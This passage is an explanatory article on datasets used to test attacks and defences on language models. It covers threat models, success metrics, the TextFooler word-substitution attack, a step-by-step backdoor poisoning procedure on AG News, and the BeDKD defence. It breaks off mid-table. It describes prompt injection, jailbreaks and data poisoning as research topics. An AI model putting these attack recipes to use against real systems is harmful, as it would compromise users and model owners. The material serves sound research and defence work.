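# Benchmark datasets for testing attacks and defences on language models

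## What a dataset supplies in a test of an attack or a defence

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage, answer questions and follow instructions. An adversary can deliberately make it fail. Changing one word in a film review can make the model misclassify it, and a sentence hidden in a web page can make the model ignore its user's instructions. Researchers measure how often an attack works, or how much less often it works after they add a defence. For both, they need a dataset, which is a fixed collection of examples that anyone can obtain, so that different groups can compare their results.

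Many of the datasets used in these tests contain material unrelated to security, such as film reviews, news articles, books, algebra problems and small pictures. Other people collected them to train or grade models on ordinary tasks.

A test needs inputs, a correct answer for each input and a rule for counting a success. The Rotten Tomatoes dataset, for example, supplies 10,662 sentences from film reviews as inputs, and the label on each, "positive" or "negative", is the correct answer. These largely determine the rule, which is that an attack succeeds on a sentence if it changes the model's label from correct to wrong. Choosing this dataset therefore settles most of the test in advance. Each sentence has only one possible wrong label, the short inputs leave little room to hide a change, and mislabelling a review causes no harm.

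A news dataset with four topics lets the attacker aim for a particular wrong answer. With images, pixel values are continuous, so the researcher can require that no pixel change by more than a small amount ε, and a person will still see the same object. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that in text, by contrast, replacing a single word can produce a broken sentence or drastically change its meaning. If the meaning changes, the dataset's label may no longer be correct, in which case a right answer from the model is counted as a successful attack.

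Datasets of books are usually used to test whether a model saw a given text in training, so someone has to know independently whether it did. For a list of harmful requests, the correct answer is a refusal, and a person or a second model has to judge whether a reply amounts to one.

### The threat model

A dataset does not specify who the attacker is, so researchers do that in a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest current vocabulary for threat models in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They divide attackers' aims into disrupting a service, forcing wrong outputs, obtaining private information and, for models that generate content, getting around the owner's restrictions on use.

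The standard terms for an attacker's knowledge are white-box, for one who knows everything about the system, including its parameters, and black-box, for one who knows little or nothing and can usually only send queries. Grey-box covers the range between. Attackers also differ in their access. One may control part of the training data, another the documents that a model reads while it works. An attacker who can only send queries can estimate which changes push the model towards an error if it returns confidence scores, but has to search more blindly if it returns only the final label.

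An attacker's resources are often expressed as a number of queries to the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000. They also caution that an evaluation may understate what someone with more time, money or luck could achieve. Two papers can therefore test attacks on the same 1,000 reviews and measure different things, if one gives the attacker the model's parameters and the other allows a hundred queries. Vassilev and colleagues say that results on defences against evasion and poisoning are routinely incomparable for this sort of reason, because the papers share neither assumptions nor methods.

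The most important assumption in testing a defence is whether the attacker knows about it. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge. Carlini and Wagner used such attacks in 2017 to get past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for each. A dataset alone cannot make a test adaptive. A defence that stops every prompt on a well-known list may still fail against an attack designed for it, so its designers also have to try to break it.

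### What each attack changes, and when

Two of the attacks, data poisoning and backdoors, begin before the model is finished. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker can tamper with the data for the first, large round of training or for later fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. The attacker has to put the trigger into training examples and later into an input to the finished model.

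An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer is still the same. The attacker targets a trained model and does not change its parameters.

Privacy attacks also happen after training. In membership inference, the attacker alters nothing and uses the model's behaviour to decide whether a given text was in its training data. The attacker must be able to query the model, and some versions of the attack also use its parameters. In extraction, the attacker varies the prompt, often supplying the opening words of a passage, to make the model reproduce text from its training data. This differs from "model extraction", which is the theft of a model's parameters or design.

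Prompt injection means placing instructions in data that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. The model is working for someone other than the attacker, and that person is often the victim. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly.) In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user, who rewords a request so that the model complies with something its developers trained it to refuse. Both attacks happen during deployment. Jailbreak methods range from role-play and encoded text to character strings found by a search algorithm. The same kind of access allows prompt leakage, in which a user gets a model to reveal the hidden instructions that an application's developer wrote for it.

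This list is shorter than some. *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 technical papers on large models, has ten categories, including attacks that increase a model's energy use and delay its answers. Jailbreaks, adversarial examples and backdoors are the most studied in those papers.

### Counting success

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked:

clean accuracy = inputs classified correctly without an attack ÷ all inputs

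Accuracy under attack uses the same denominator:

accuracy under attack = inputs still classified correctly after the attack ÷ all inputs

The attack success rate, or ASR, divides successful attacks by the attempts that were eligible to succeed. For a classifier under an attack that aims at any wrong answer, this becomes:

ASR = inputs classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it ÷ inputs classified correctly before the attack

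Suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 film reviews correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 690 of those 920. Clean accuracy is 92%. The attack success rate (ASR) is 690 ÷ 920, or 75%. The model still gets 230 of the 1,000 reviews right, so accuracy under attack is 23%.

The ASR excludes the remaining 80 reviews because the model got them wrong before the attack. If a researcher counted them as successes, the ASR would rise to 77%, and an "attack" that changed nothing would score 8%. On a model with a clean accuracy of 60%, the same empty attack would score 40%. Counting the 80 reviews as failures would lower the ASR to 69% and penalise the attack for the model's own mistakes. The formal definition of an adversarial example that Zhang and colleagues gave in 2019 also excludes these reviews. For a model f, an input x with correct answer y, and a changed input x′, it requires both that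 f(x) = y and that f(x′) ≠ y.

As long as the attacker leaves the already-wrong inputs alone, one figure follows from the others:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model classifies 600 of the reviews correctly, and the attack succeeds on 390 of them. Its ASR is 65%, which looks better than the first model's 75%, but it ends with 210 correct answers and the first model ends with 230. A paper that reports only one of these figures can therefore mislead readers even if the figure is correct.

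A defence can also achieve a low ASR by ruining the model. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything never changes its answer, so its ASR is zero, but its clean accuracy on an evenly split set of reviews is only 50%. Real defences can also reduce accuracy this far. One example is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in stricter settings, one common form of this noise can reduce accuracy on SST-2, another two-label set of film-review sentences, to about 50%, no better than guessing. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data, usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat as well. Results for a defence should therefore include clean accuracy alongside the ASR.

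Which examples can be used to measure an attack's success depends on the attack. If a backdoor's trigger is supposed to make the model label any review "positive", only reviews whose correct label is "negative" can show that it works. If the test also includes positive reviews, an accurate model that ignores the trigger would appear to have an ASR of 50% on a balanced set. Similarly, a request that the model answers without a jailbreak can't show that the jailbreak works.

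Membership inference needs its own measure. The attacker computes a score for each text and declares every text on one side of a threshold a member of the training data. In one of the simplest and most widely used versions the score is the model's loss, a number that is low when the model predicts a text well; a loss below the threshold counts as a sign that the model trained on the text. Two rates describe the outcome:

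true-positive rate = members that the attack flags ÷ all members

false-positive rate = non-members that the attack flags ÷ all non-members

A looser threshold raises the true-positive and false-positive rates together, so the first is hard to interpret without the second. Researchers therefore set the threshold to give a fixed, low false-positive rate, often 1%, and report the true-positive rate there. In a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 1% means the attack wrongly flags 10 texts. If it also flags 50 members, its true-positive rate is only 5%, but 50 of the 60 flagged texts are members. If a looser threshold flags 600 members and 400 non-members, the true-positive rate rises to 60%, but only 600 of the 1,000 flagged texts are members, compared with about 500 if the texts were flagged at random.

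A common alternative, the area under the curve (AUC), summarises performance across all thresholds, so it obscures the difference between identifying a few members reliably and making many doubtful guesses. All of these figures depend on members and non-members being otherwise alike. If they differ in another way, such as age, the attack may be detecting that difference rather than membership.

### General corpora and purpose-built sets

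A general corpus is a dataset collected for an ordinary language or vision task and reused to test attacks or defences. A purpose-built set, such as a list of harmful requests, is made to test security or safety. Chen and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to May 2026, distinguish the two in their dataset tables. Eleven entries are general corpora and four are benchmarks for security or bias, though all four concern bias or related behaviour, such as a model's habit of agreeing with its user. Every dataset that the tables connect with poisoning, prompt injection or prompt leakage is a general corpus. The survey discusses two purpose-built benchmarks for poisoning and backdoors elsewhere, BackdoorLLM and PoisonBench, so the tables somewhat overstate the shortage of purpose-built sets for such attacks.

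Testing jailbreaks takes requests that a model ought to refuse. An ordinary corpus contains few of these, so researchers wrote their own. Vassilev and colleagues list six such sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. They also name AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions in the data a tool returns can hijack an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools).

In practice, general corpora and sets of harmful requests differ mostly in how answers are scored. A general corpus usually comes with thousands of labels and an undisputed scoring rule, but failure at its task may matter little. A harmful request is closer to the failure that people worry about, but somebody must decide what counts as compliance, and reasonable judges can disagree. Habit also influences which dataset researchers choose.

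The sizes in the table below are the counts Chen and colleagues give. The years refer to the version researchers commonly use, which is sometimes later than the original collection.

| Dataset | Content | Year | Original purpose | Attacks tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 training sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 2013 | Sentiment classification | Adversarial examples, poisoning, backdoors |
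| IMDB | 50,000 labelled film reviews | 2011 | Sentiment classification | Adversarial examples, poisoning, backdoors |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 10,662 film-review sentences, positive or negative | 2005 | Sentiment classification | Adversarial examples, prompt leakage |
| AG News | 127,600 news items in four topics | 2015 | Topic classification | Adversarial examples, poisoning, backdoors |
| Gigaword | About 4 million pairs of news text and summary | 2015 | Summarisation | Prompt injection |
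| BookCorpus | 11,038 books | 2015 | Matching books with their film versions | Poisoning, tests of memorisation |
| Books3 | Full texts of published books | 2020 | Training language models | Membership inference, extraction |
| BookMIA | Book excerpts marked as members or non-members | 2023 | Testing membership inference | Membership inference |
| AQuA | 97,975 algebra questions | 2017 | Solving and explaining algebra problems | Prompt manipulation and other attacks on reasoning |
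| GSM8K | School arithmetic word problems with worked solutions | 2021 | Testing multi-step reasoning | Adversarial examples and backdoors aimed at reasoning |
| MNIST | Small grey images of handwritten digits | 1998 | Handwriting recognition | Adversarial examples, backdoors |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in ten classes | 2009 | Object recognition | Adversarial examples, backdoors, membership inference |
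| AdvBench | Harmful requests and harmful strings | 2023 | Testing jailbreaks | Jailbreaks |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests in several categories | 2024 | Comparing jailbreaks and defences | Jailbreaks |

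## Movie reviews (SST-2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes) and word-substitution attacks

In a word-substitution attack, a researcher replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms until a classifier's output changes. Film reviews suit these attacks because almost anyone can tell whether a reworded review is still favourable. The usual datasets are Rotten Tomatoes, SST-2 and IMDB. They differ in the length of their texts and in how they were labelled, and SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes share much of their text.

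### How the reviews got their labels

Bo Pang and Lillian Lee assembled the Rotten Tomatoes dataset in 2005 from the review site of that name. It has 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences, which are short quotations the site shows from critics' reviews. Pang and Lee labelled each quotation using the site's verdict on the whole review, positive for "fresh" and negative for "rotten", rather than having someone read it. A sentence praising a film's photography therefore counts as negative if it comes from a "rotten" review.

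In 2013, Richard Socher and colleagues at Stanford reused the Rotten Tomatoes sentences. They split each one into its grammatical phrases and paid crowd workers to rate every phrase from very negative to very positive. SST-2, the two-label version of this Stanford Sentiment Treebank, drops the neutral ratings and merges the rest into positive and negative. Its labels therefore record people's judgments of the exact words they read. Because the two datasets share sentences, a result on SST-2 only weakly confirms the same result on Rotten Tomatoes, and a model trained on one may already have seen test sentences from the other.

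IMDB, which Andrew Maas and colleagues released in 2011, contains 50,000 full reviews by users of the Internet Movie Database, half for training and half for testing. The labels are based on the reviewers' star ratings, with four or fewer out of ten counted as negative and seven or more as positive. The dataset excludes reviews with ratings in between, so it has few lukewarm reviews, which would be the hardest to classify. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports an average length of 215 words for IMDB and 20 for Rotten Tomatoes, so an attacker has about ten times as many words to choose from in an IMDB review.

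The name "SST-2" refers to two different training sets, one of 6,920 whole sentences and one of 67,349 phrases, many of them only a few words long. The GLUE collection of language tasks made the phrase version popular. Papers often don't say which version they use. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of attacked texts, describes SST-2 as 68,221 movie reviews. That figure is the 67,349 phrases plus the 872 validation sentences, so most of these "reviews" are fragments.

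The difference matters most when the attacker changes the training data. A researcher who poisons 1% of SST-2 to plant a backdoor alters about 670 examples in the phrase version and about 70 in the sentence version. The choice of version may also matter for word substitution, since a model trained on phrases learns from separate labels for many short expressions. Two papers that report results "on SST-2" may not be comparable unless both say which version they used.

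### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues published TextFooler in 2019, and it remains the standard word-substitution attack. It is a black-box attack that relies on the confidence score the model returns with each label.

Take an invented review, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", which a classifier labels positive with a confidence of 0.94. TextFooler first finds the words that matter most to the classifier. It deletes each word in turn and measures the change:

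importance of a word = confidence in the original label with the word − confidence without it

If the deletion also changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for the new label. Suppose deleting "superb" lowers the confidence in "positive" from 0.94 to 0.30, so the classifier predicts "negative" with confidence 0.70. The importance of "superb" is then (0.94 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.06), or 1.28. Deleting "acting" lowers the confidence to 0.90, for a score of 0.04, and deleting "plot" lowers it to 0.93, for a score of 0.01. Deleting "thin" makes the classifier more confident, so its score is below zero. TextFooler discards stop words such as "the" and "but" because changing them tends to break the grammar.

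TextFooler then looks for replacements for the top word. Every word in its vocabulary has a vector, a list of numbers that other researchers adjusted so that synonyms are close together and antonyms far apart. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original meets a set minimum. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. Jin and colleagues give the minimum as 0.7, while Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give it as 0.5.

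For "superb", the list might contain "excellent", "magnificent", "grand", "proud" and "superbly". A part-of-speech filter removes "superbly" because it is an adverb. TextFooler puts each remaining word into the sentence and uses a second model, a sentence encoder, to compare the new sentence with the old one. It discards the word if the similarity falls below a threshold, as it might for "proud".

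TextFooler then queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. Suppose the confidence in "positive" is 0.93 with "excellent", 0.90 with "magnificent" and 0.58 with "grand". None of these changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "grand", which lowers the confidence most, and moves on to "acting". Replacing "acting" with "performing" lowers the confidence to 0.44, which changes the label to "negative". The attack then stops with the sentence "The plot is thin but the performing is grand". If several candidates had changed the label, TextFooler would have picked the one that kept the sentence closest to the original.

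Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. They attacked a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM), both older kinds of neural network, and BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters that they trained further as a classifier. The ASR column below is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR | Words changed | Queries per text |
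|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Rotten Tomatoes | 78.0% | 2.8% | 96.4% | 14.3% | 123 |
| CNN | IMDB | 89.2% | 0.0% | 100% | 3.5% | 524 |
| LSTM | Rotten Tomatoes | 80.7% | 3.1% | 96.2% | 14.9% | 126 |
| LSTM | IMDB | 89.8% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 5.1% | 666 |
| BERT | Rotten Tomatoes | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| BERT | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

The attacker needs to change a smaller share of the words in longer reviews, but makes many more queries. Much of the attack's success comes from ranking the words by importance. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

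Jin and colleagues also tried adversarial training as a defence, and accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five training runs per dataset and found no significant gain. Because robustness varied so much between runs, they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model of each kind and happened to get a good one.

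### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The models in these results are now outdated, but researchers still use the attack. *RTD-Guard* (2026) proposes a detector for attacked text, tests it on TextFooler and three other word-level attacks from 2019 and 2020, and describes all four as state of the art. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) also relies on attacks of that age, explaining that TextAttack, the software library that provides them ready-made, has limited support for newer methods.

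The models being attacked have not changed much either. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) used TextFooler and a similar attack, BERT-Attack, on SST-2 against BERT and a 250-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) defend the choice of small BERT-type models, arguing that they were better than generative language models at many classification tasks.

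These scores can't replace a test of a current assistant. TextFooler needs a confidence score at every step, and a model that replies only "positive" or "negative" doesn't provide one. A current model was also probably trained on these reviews, perhaps with their labels, so a correct answer on the original review may be partly due to memorization.

### Whether the changed review keeps its label

TextFooler cannot directly check that a changed review still has the same correct label. It keeps the original label for any sentence that passes its filters, but the filters let through some odd results. Morris and colleagues show a Rotten Tomatoes sentence in which "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which is arguably the correct label for the new sentence.

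Jin and colleagues asked two native speakers to judge 100 attacked Rotten Tomatoes sentences. The judges' labels agreed with those for the originals 92% of the time, and the attacked sentences scored 0.91 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means "similar". Morris and colleagues thought the similarity question was too easy, since two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They instead asked crowd workers whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and collected ten answers for each of 100 examples per attack and dataset. They set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

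They then tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed that the changes preserved meaning. The new version, TFAdjusted, requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between the swapped words and 0.98 between the sentences, and rejects any change that adds an error according to a grammar checker. The meaning score on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but the ASR fell from 86.6% to 10.6% there and from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB. Most of the drop came from the word-similarity threshold. Removing only that threshold raised the ASR on Rotten Tomatoes to 52.9%, while removing only the grammar check barely changed it.

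TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but its filters were looser. The same experiment compared the two search methods using TextFooler's filters for both. GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences and TextFooler's on 91.1%, although GeneticAttack's needed over 40 times as many queries. When a paper introduces a new search and new filters together, its results therefore can't show which one raised the ASR.

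The share of real attacks may be higher than 10.6%. Morris and colleagues measured whether meaning was preserved, and a word substitution can change a sentence's meaning somewhat without changing its correct label. Replacing "superb" with "decent", for example, weakens the praise, but the review is still favourable. Strict thresholds also reject some harmless synonyms.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether people still agree with a review's label after an attack. They ran nine word-level attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp restaurant and business reviews. They showed over 3,000 attacked and original texts to 378 people, who marked each one positive or negative without knowing whether it had been attacked. People agreed with the dataset's label 88.78% of the time on original texts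 and 71.86% on attacked ones. The first figure is a useful baseline because it shows how often readers disagree with the dataset even without an attack.

Individual attacks varied widely around the average. TextFooler's examples kept their labels 85.9% of the time, a rate not significantly below that of the original texts. For BAE and CLARE the figure was 55.4%, close to chance. Both use a language model to find words that fit the gap, and "dreadful" fits most gaps in a film review as well as "delightful" does. Dyrmishi and colleagues used no text longer than 50 words, so their results provide little evidence about IMDB reviews of ordinary length.

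TextFooler therefore preserves labels better than its critics might suggest, and close to as well as Jin and colleagues claimed. Its weakness is that the text looks tampered with. People suspected a computer had altered 61.5% of its examples, compared with 21.43% of the originals.

Asthana and colleagues found worse figures in TCAB, which holds 1.5 million successful attacks by twelve methods on six datasets. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 attacked texts from 1 to 5, and only 50.7% of the SST-2 examples and 52.4% of the IMDB examples kept their labels. The rule was stricter than Dyrmishi and colleagues' forced choice, since a median rating of exactly 3 counted as a lost label, and the mix of attacks was different. But some examples clearly lost their labels. For instance, an attack called IGA changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", which counted as a success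 when the classifier predicted "positive".

Word substitutions that change a review's true label can inflate the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose an attack has an ASR of 80%, but only 55% of its successes keep their true label. The attack has then found true adversarial examples for 44% of the eligible reviews. For another 36%, the classifier may have labelled the altered text correctly.

Boxin Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE in 2021 by running 14 attacks on tasks from GLUE, including SST-2. They reported that about 90% of the resulting examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too, so they filtered the examples, first automatically and then with human annotators, and kept about 5,000. Because these examples are fixed and were aimed at the models of 2021, a later model can do well on them without having faced an attack designed for it. In 2023 Wang and colleagues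 found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE, but that both remained vulnerable to new examples made by attacking smaller open models.

### How a badly calibrated model can look robust

Raina and colleagues showed on Rotten Tomatoes that a classifier's confidence scores can make an attack look too weak, whereas word substitutions that change a review's true label make it look too strong. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, but many classifiers are overconfident and are right less often than that. Extreme overconfidence blocks attacks such as TextFooler, which depend on small changes in the confidence score.

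A classifier computes a raw score, l, for each label and converts the scores into confidences. The conversion can include a number T, called the temperature:

confidence in label c = exp(l_c ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(l_i ÷ T) over all labels i

Dividing every raw score by the same positive T doesn't change which label scores highest, so clean accuracy stays the same. But a small T pushes the confidence in that label towards 100%. Suppose the score for "positive" is 3 points above the score for "negative", and deleting a word reduces the gap to 2. With T = 1, the confidence falls from 0.953 to 0.881, so TextFooler ranks the word as important. With T = 0.1, it falls from 0.9999999999999 to 0.999999998. Unless the attacker sees many decimal places, all the words seem equally unimportant, and the ranking is little better than the random one that badly weakened the attack in Jin and colleagues' test.

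Raina and colleagues did this deliberately to DeBERTa, a later BERT-type model. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96% and the model's understanding of reviews did not change, but accuracy rose from 17.82% to 54.35% under TextFooler and from 20.11% to 65.60% under DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

The same thing can happen by accident. Some forms of adversarial training rescale the training signal at each step, a technique called gradient normalisation, and Raina and colleagues found that this made models extremely overconfident. One standard training method raised accuracy under TextFooler by about two points, to 19.92%. Adding gradient normalisation raised it to 58.02%. Much of the apparent gain disappeared when Raina and colleagues recalibrated such models before attacking them, which is a simple adaptive attack. A defence paper that reports high accuracy under TextFooler without trying this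 attack has not ruled out overconfidence, the most likely explanation.

### The case for attacking something other than reviews

Nobody obviously gains when a classifier misreads a film review. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that papers claiming to reveal security problems should test on tasks where someone would gain from the classifier's mistakes. Their collection, Advbench, contains ten datasets covering five such tasks: detecting misinformation, disinformation, toxic comments, spam and sensitive information. It shares its name with an unrelated list of harmful requests from 2023.

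They also object to the usual threat model. Someone posting abuse learns only whether the filter let the message through, not how confident it was, and can't send it hundreds of trial versions. The poster also doesn't care whether the changes are visible, because a reader can still understand an insult with a stray space in the middle. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues had similarly questioned whether attacks limited to small changes match any realistic threat.

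Chen, Gao and colleagues wrote ROCKET to imitate such people, using only changes that anyone could make by hand. It adds harmless words such as "peace" to the message, then inserts spaces, drops letters or swaps them. It uses only the filter's decision. The table gives the ASR on one dataset per task.

| Task | Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN | 0.4% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
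| Disinformation | Amazon-LB | 9.0% | 43.0% | 38.7% |
| Toxic comments | HSOL | 10.4% | 56.8% | 72.4% |
| Spam | SpamAssassin | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | 23.9% | 90.3% | 84.5% |

TextFooler succeeded on more than 85% of reviews with every model that Jin and colleagues tried, but it fails almost completely on spam and does poorly on the other datasets. Chen, Gao and colleagues trained their own target models, so the dataset may not be the only reason, but the gap is far too wide to use a result on reviews to estimate how an attack would do against a spam filter. BERT-Attack beats ROCKET on three of the five datasets but needs many more queries. On SpamAssassin, it needed 4,336 queries per message and ROCKET needed 60.

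*RTD-Guard* leaves misspellings, a crude form of attack, out of its tests because spell-checkers often catch them. That may be true where a spell-checker is running, but ROCKET's 72.4% on toxic tweets is a reason to check that assumption.

Film reviews are still a reasonable choice for some experiments. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose sentiment for their study of 378 participants because anyone can judge it without special knowledge. Security datasets often have labels that are harder to defend. In LUN, "untrusted" means that the article came from one of a few satirical, hoax or propaganda outlets, so a classifier can do well by recognising the style of *The Onion*. In Amazon-LB, the label records whether Amazon had verified the review, not whether the review is honest. Chen, Gao and colleagues accept that researchers also use adversarial examples for purposes other than security, such as explaining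 a model's decisions or improving its training. When researchers want to compare two search methods or expose a fault like miscalibration, it helps to have a task that is well understood and easy to run, and it hardly matters that nobody would attack it.

Movie reviews are a less convincing proxy where the attack's success depends on how people express sentiment. The sentiment of a short review often depends on one or two adjectives, which the attack ranks as important and replaces. Abuse seems to survive rewording better. In TCAB, human readers still found about 81% of the attacked toxic comments toxic, while about half of the attacked film reviews kept their sentiment. An attack that works well on reviews may therefore succeed partly by changing their meaning, which is no use to a spammer whose message has to stay the same.

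## AG News and backdoors planted in training data

AG News is a collection of short news items in four topics: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. It has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items, both divided equally among the topics. Researchers use it for word-substitution attacks, which require new changes for every text, but its size makes it especially useful for testing backdoors. A backdoor attacker tampers with the training data once, and afterwards the same trigger should work on almost any text. With AG News, a researcher can poison a small share of the training items and still have plenty of examples.

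### Where the news items came from

ComeToMyHead, an academic news search engine that began running in July 2004, gathered the AG News articles from more than 2,000 sources. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, took the four largest categories from a collection of 496,835 articles and kept only each article's title and description. The categories originally ranged from 41,194 articles for Sci/Tech to 81,456 for World, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015). The researchers drew 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items at random from each category, so the classes are equal in size.

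A typical item is a headline and a sentence or two, such as "Car prices down across the board" followed by a sentence on the falling cost of new and second-hand cars. The *ag news* page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, shows items of 100 to about 1,000 characters. Many contain leftover code from the original web pages, such as "#36;46" where the article had "$46". Some stories appear twice with small differences, so a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

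A few labels are doubtful, such as Business for an article about a Philippine blues band, but most topics are easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. The most accurate method in the 2015 paper only counted words and short sequences of words, and it got 7.64% of the test items wrong, compared with about 6% for BERT.

The dataset's documentation on Hugging Face lists the licence as unknown and leaves most questions about how the data was collected unanswered. Its one sample item announces a new iPad, but Apple didn't launch the iPad until 2010, so the item probably isn't from the dataset.

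### A backdoor test, step by step

The researcher first chooses a trigger, such as a rare word, and a target class, such as "Sports". The goal is a classifier that labels any item containing the trigger as "Sports" but otherwise works normally.

The researcher then poisons part of the training data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the researcher picks 1,200 of the 120,000 training items, all from the three classes other than "Sports", inserts the trigger into each and changes its label to "Sports". The classifier trains on these and the 118,800 unchanged items. Nothing else in the data connects the trigger with a topic, so the classifier can easily learn to associate the trigger with "Sports".

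The researcher measures clean accuracy on all 7,600 test items without the trigger. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the researcher inserts the trigger into the 5,700 test items from the three topics other than "Sports" and counts how many the classifier labels "Sports". If it labels 5,643 of them "Sports", the ASR is 99%.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. The first is to run the poisoned classifier on the same 5,700 items without the trigger, since it may already mistake a few of them for sports news. The second is to run an unpoisoned classifier on the items with the trigger. This matters when the trigger is a whole sentence or a way of rewriting the text, because that change alone might make an item look more like sports news.

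### A defence tested on AG News, SST-2 and OLID

In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test to evaluate a method for removing backdoors. They assume that a user has downloaded a poisoned dataset and trained a classifier on it without noticing, and that the user also has a few items known to be clean.

BeDKD first copies the poisoned classifier and trains the copy on clean items with deliberately wrong labels, which makes it misclassify ordinary text. Because none of these items contains the trigger, the copy mostly keeps the link between the trigger and the target class. A second term in the training objective helps preserve this link by keeping the copy's internal values close to the original's.

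BeDKD then runs both models on the training set and compares their confidence in each class:

mean difference = sum over all classes of |original's confidence − copy's confidence| ÷ number of classes

Suppose the original gives a clean item a 96% probability of being Business and 2% of being World, while the copy gives 10% and 88%. The probabilities for the other two classes don't change, so the mean difference is (0.86 + 0.86) ÷ 4, or 0.43. For an item with the trigger, the original might give 99% for Sports and 1% for World, and the copy 95% and 5%, a mean difference of only 0.02. BeDKD treats items below a threshold as poisoned, and Wu and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.1 worked best on SST-2. BeDKD doesn't have to find every poisoned item, since 32 were enough in their tests.

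In its last stage, BeDKD starts with a fresh copy of the poisoned classifier and alternates between two kinds of training. On clean items, it trains the copy to give the correct label and to match the original classifier. On items it has identified as poisoned, it reverses the sign of the training objective, which pushes the copy away from the backdoor's answer.

Wu and colleagues tested BeDKD mainly on BERT, using AG News, the phrase version of SST-2 and OLID, a set of social media posts labelled as offensive or not. OLID has 13,240 training posts and 860 test posts. The target classes were "Sports" for AG News, "Negative" for SST-2 and "not offensive" for OLID. The tests covered six attacks. Two insert rare words or a fixed sentence, and the other four use a grammatical pattern, a poetic style, machine-written text with a particular tone, or a paraphrase by GPT-3.5.

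They compared BeDKD with five other defences. Fine-tuning trains the classifier further on clean data. ONION uses a language model to find and delete words that are out of place, and IMBERT deletes words that seem to have a suspiciously strong influence on the classifier. TextGuard divides the training data into nine groups, trains a classifier on each and combines their predictions. W2SDefense trains a separate clean model and uses it to teach the poisoned one. The table gives averages over the six attacks.

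| Defence | SST-2: ASR | SST-2: clean accuracy | OLID: ASR | OLID: clean accuracy | AG News: ASR | AG News: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.95% | 90.27% | 97.81% | 80.56% | 99.19% | 93.63% |
| Fine-tuning | 66.53% | 88.92% | 84.41% | 79.60% | 60.47% | 92.58% |
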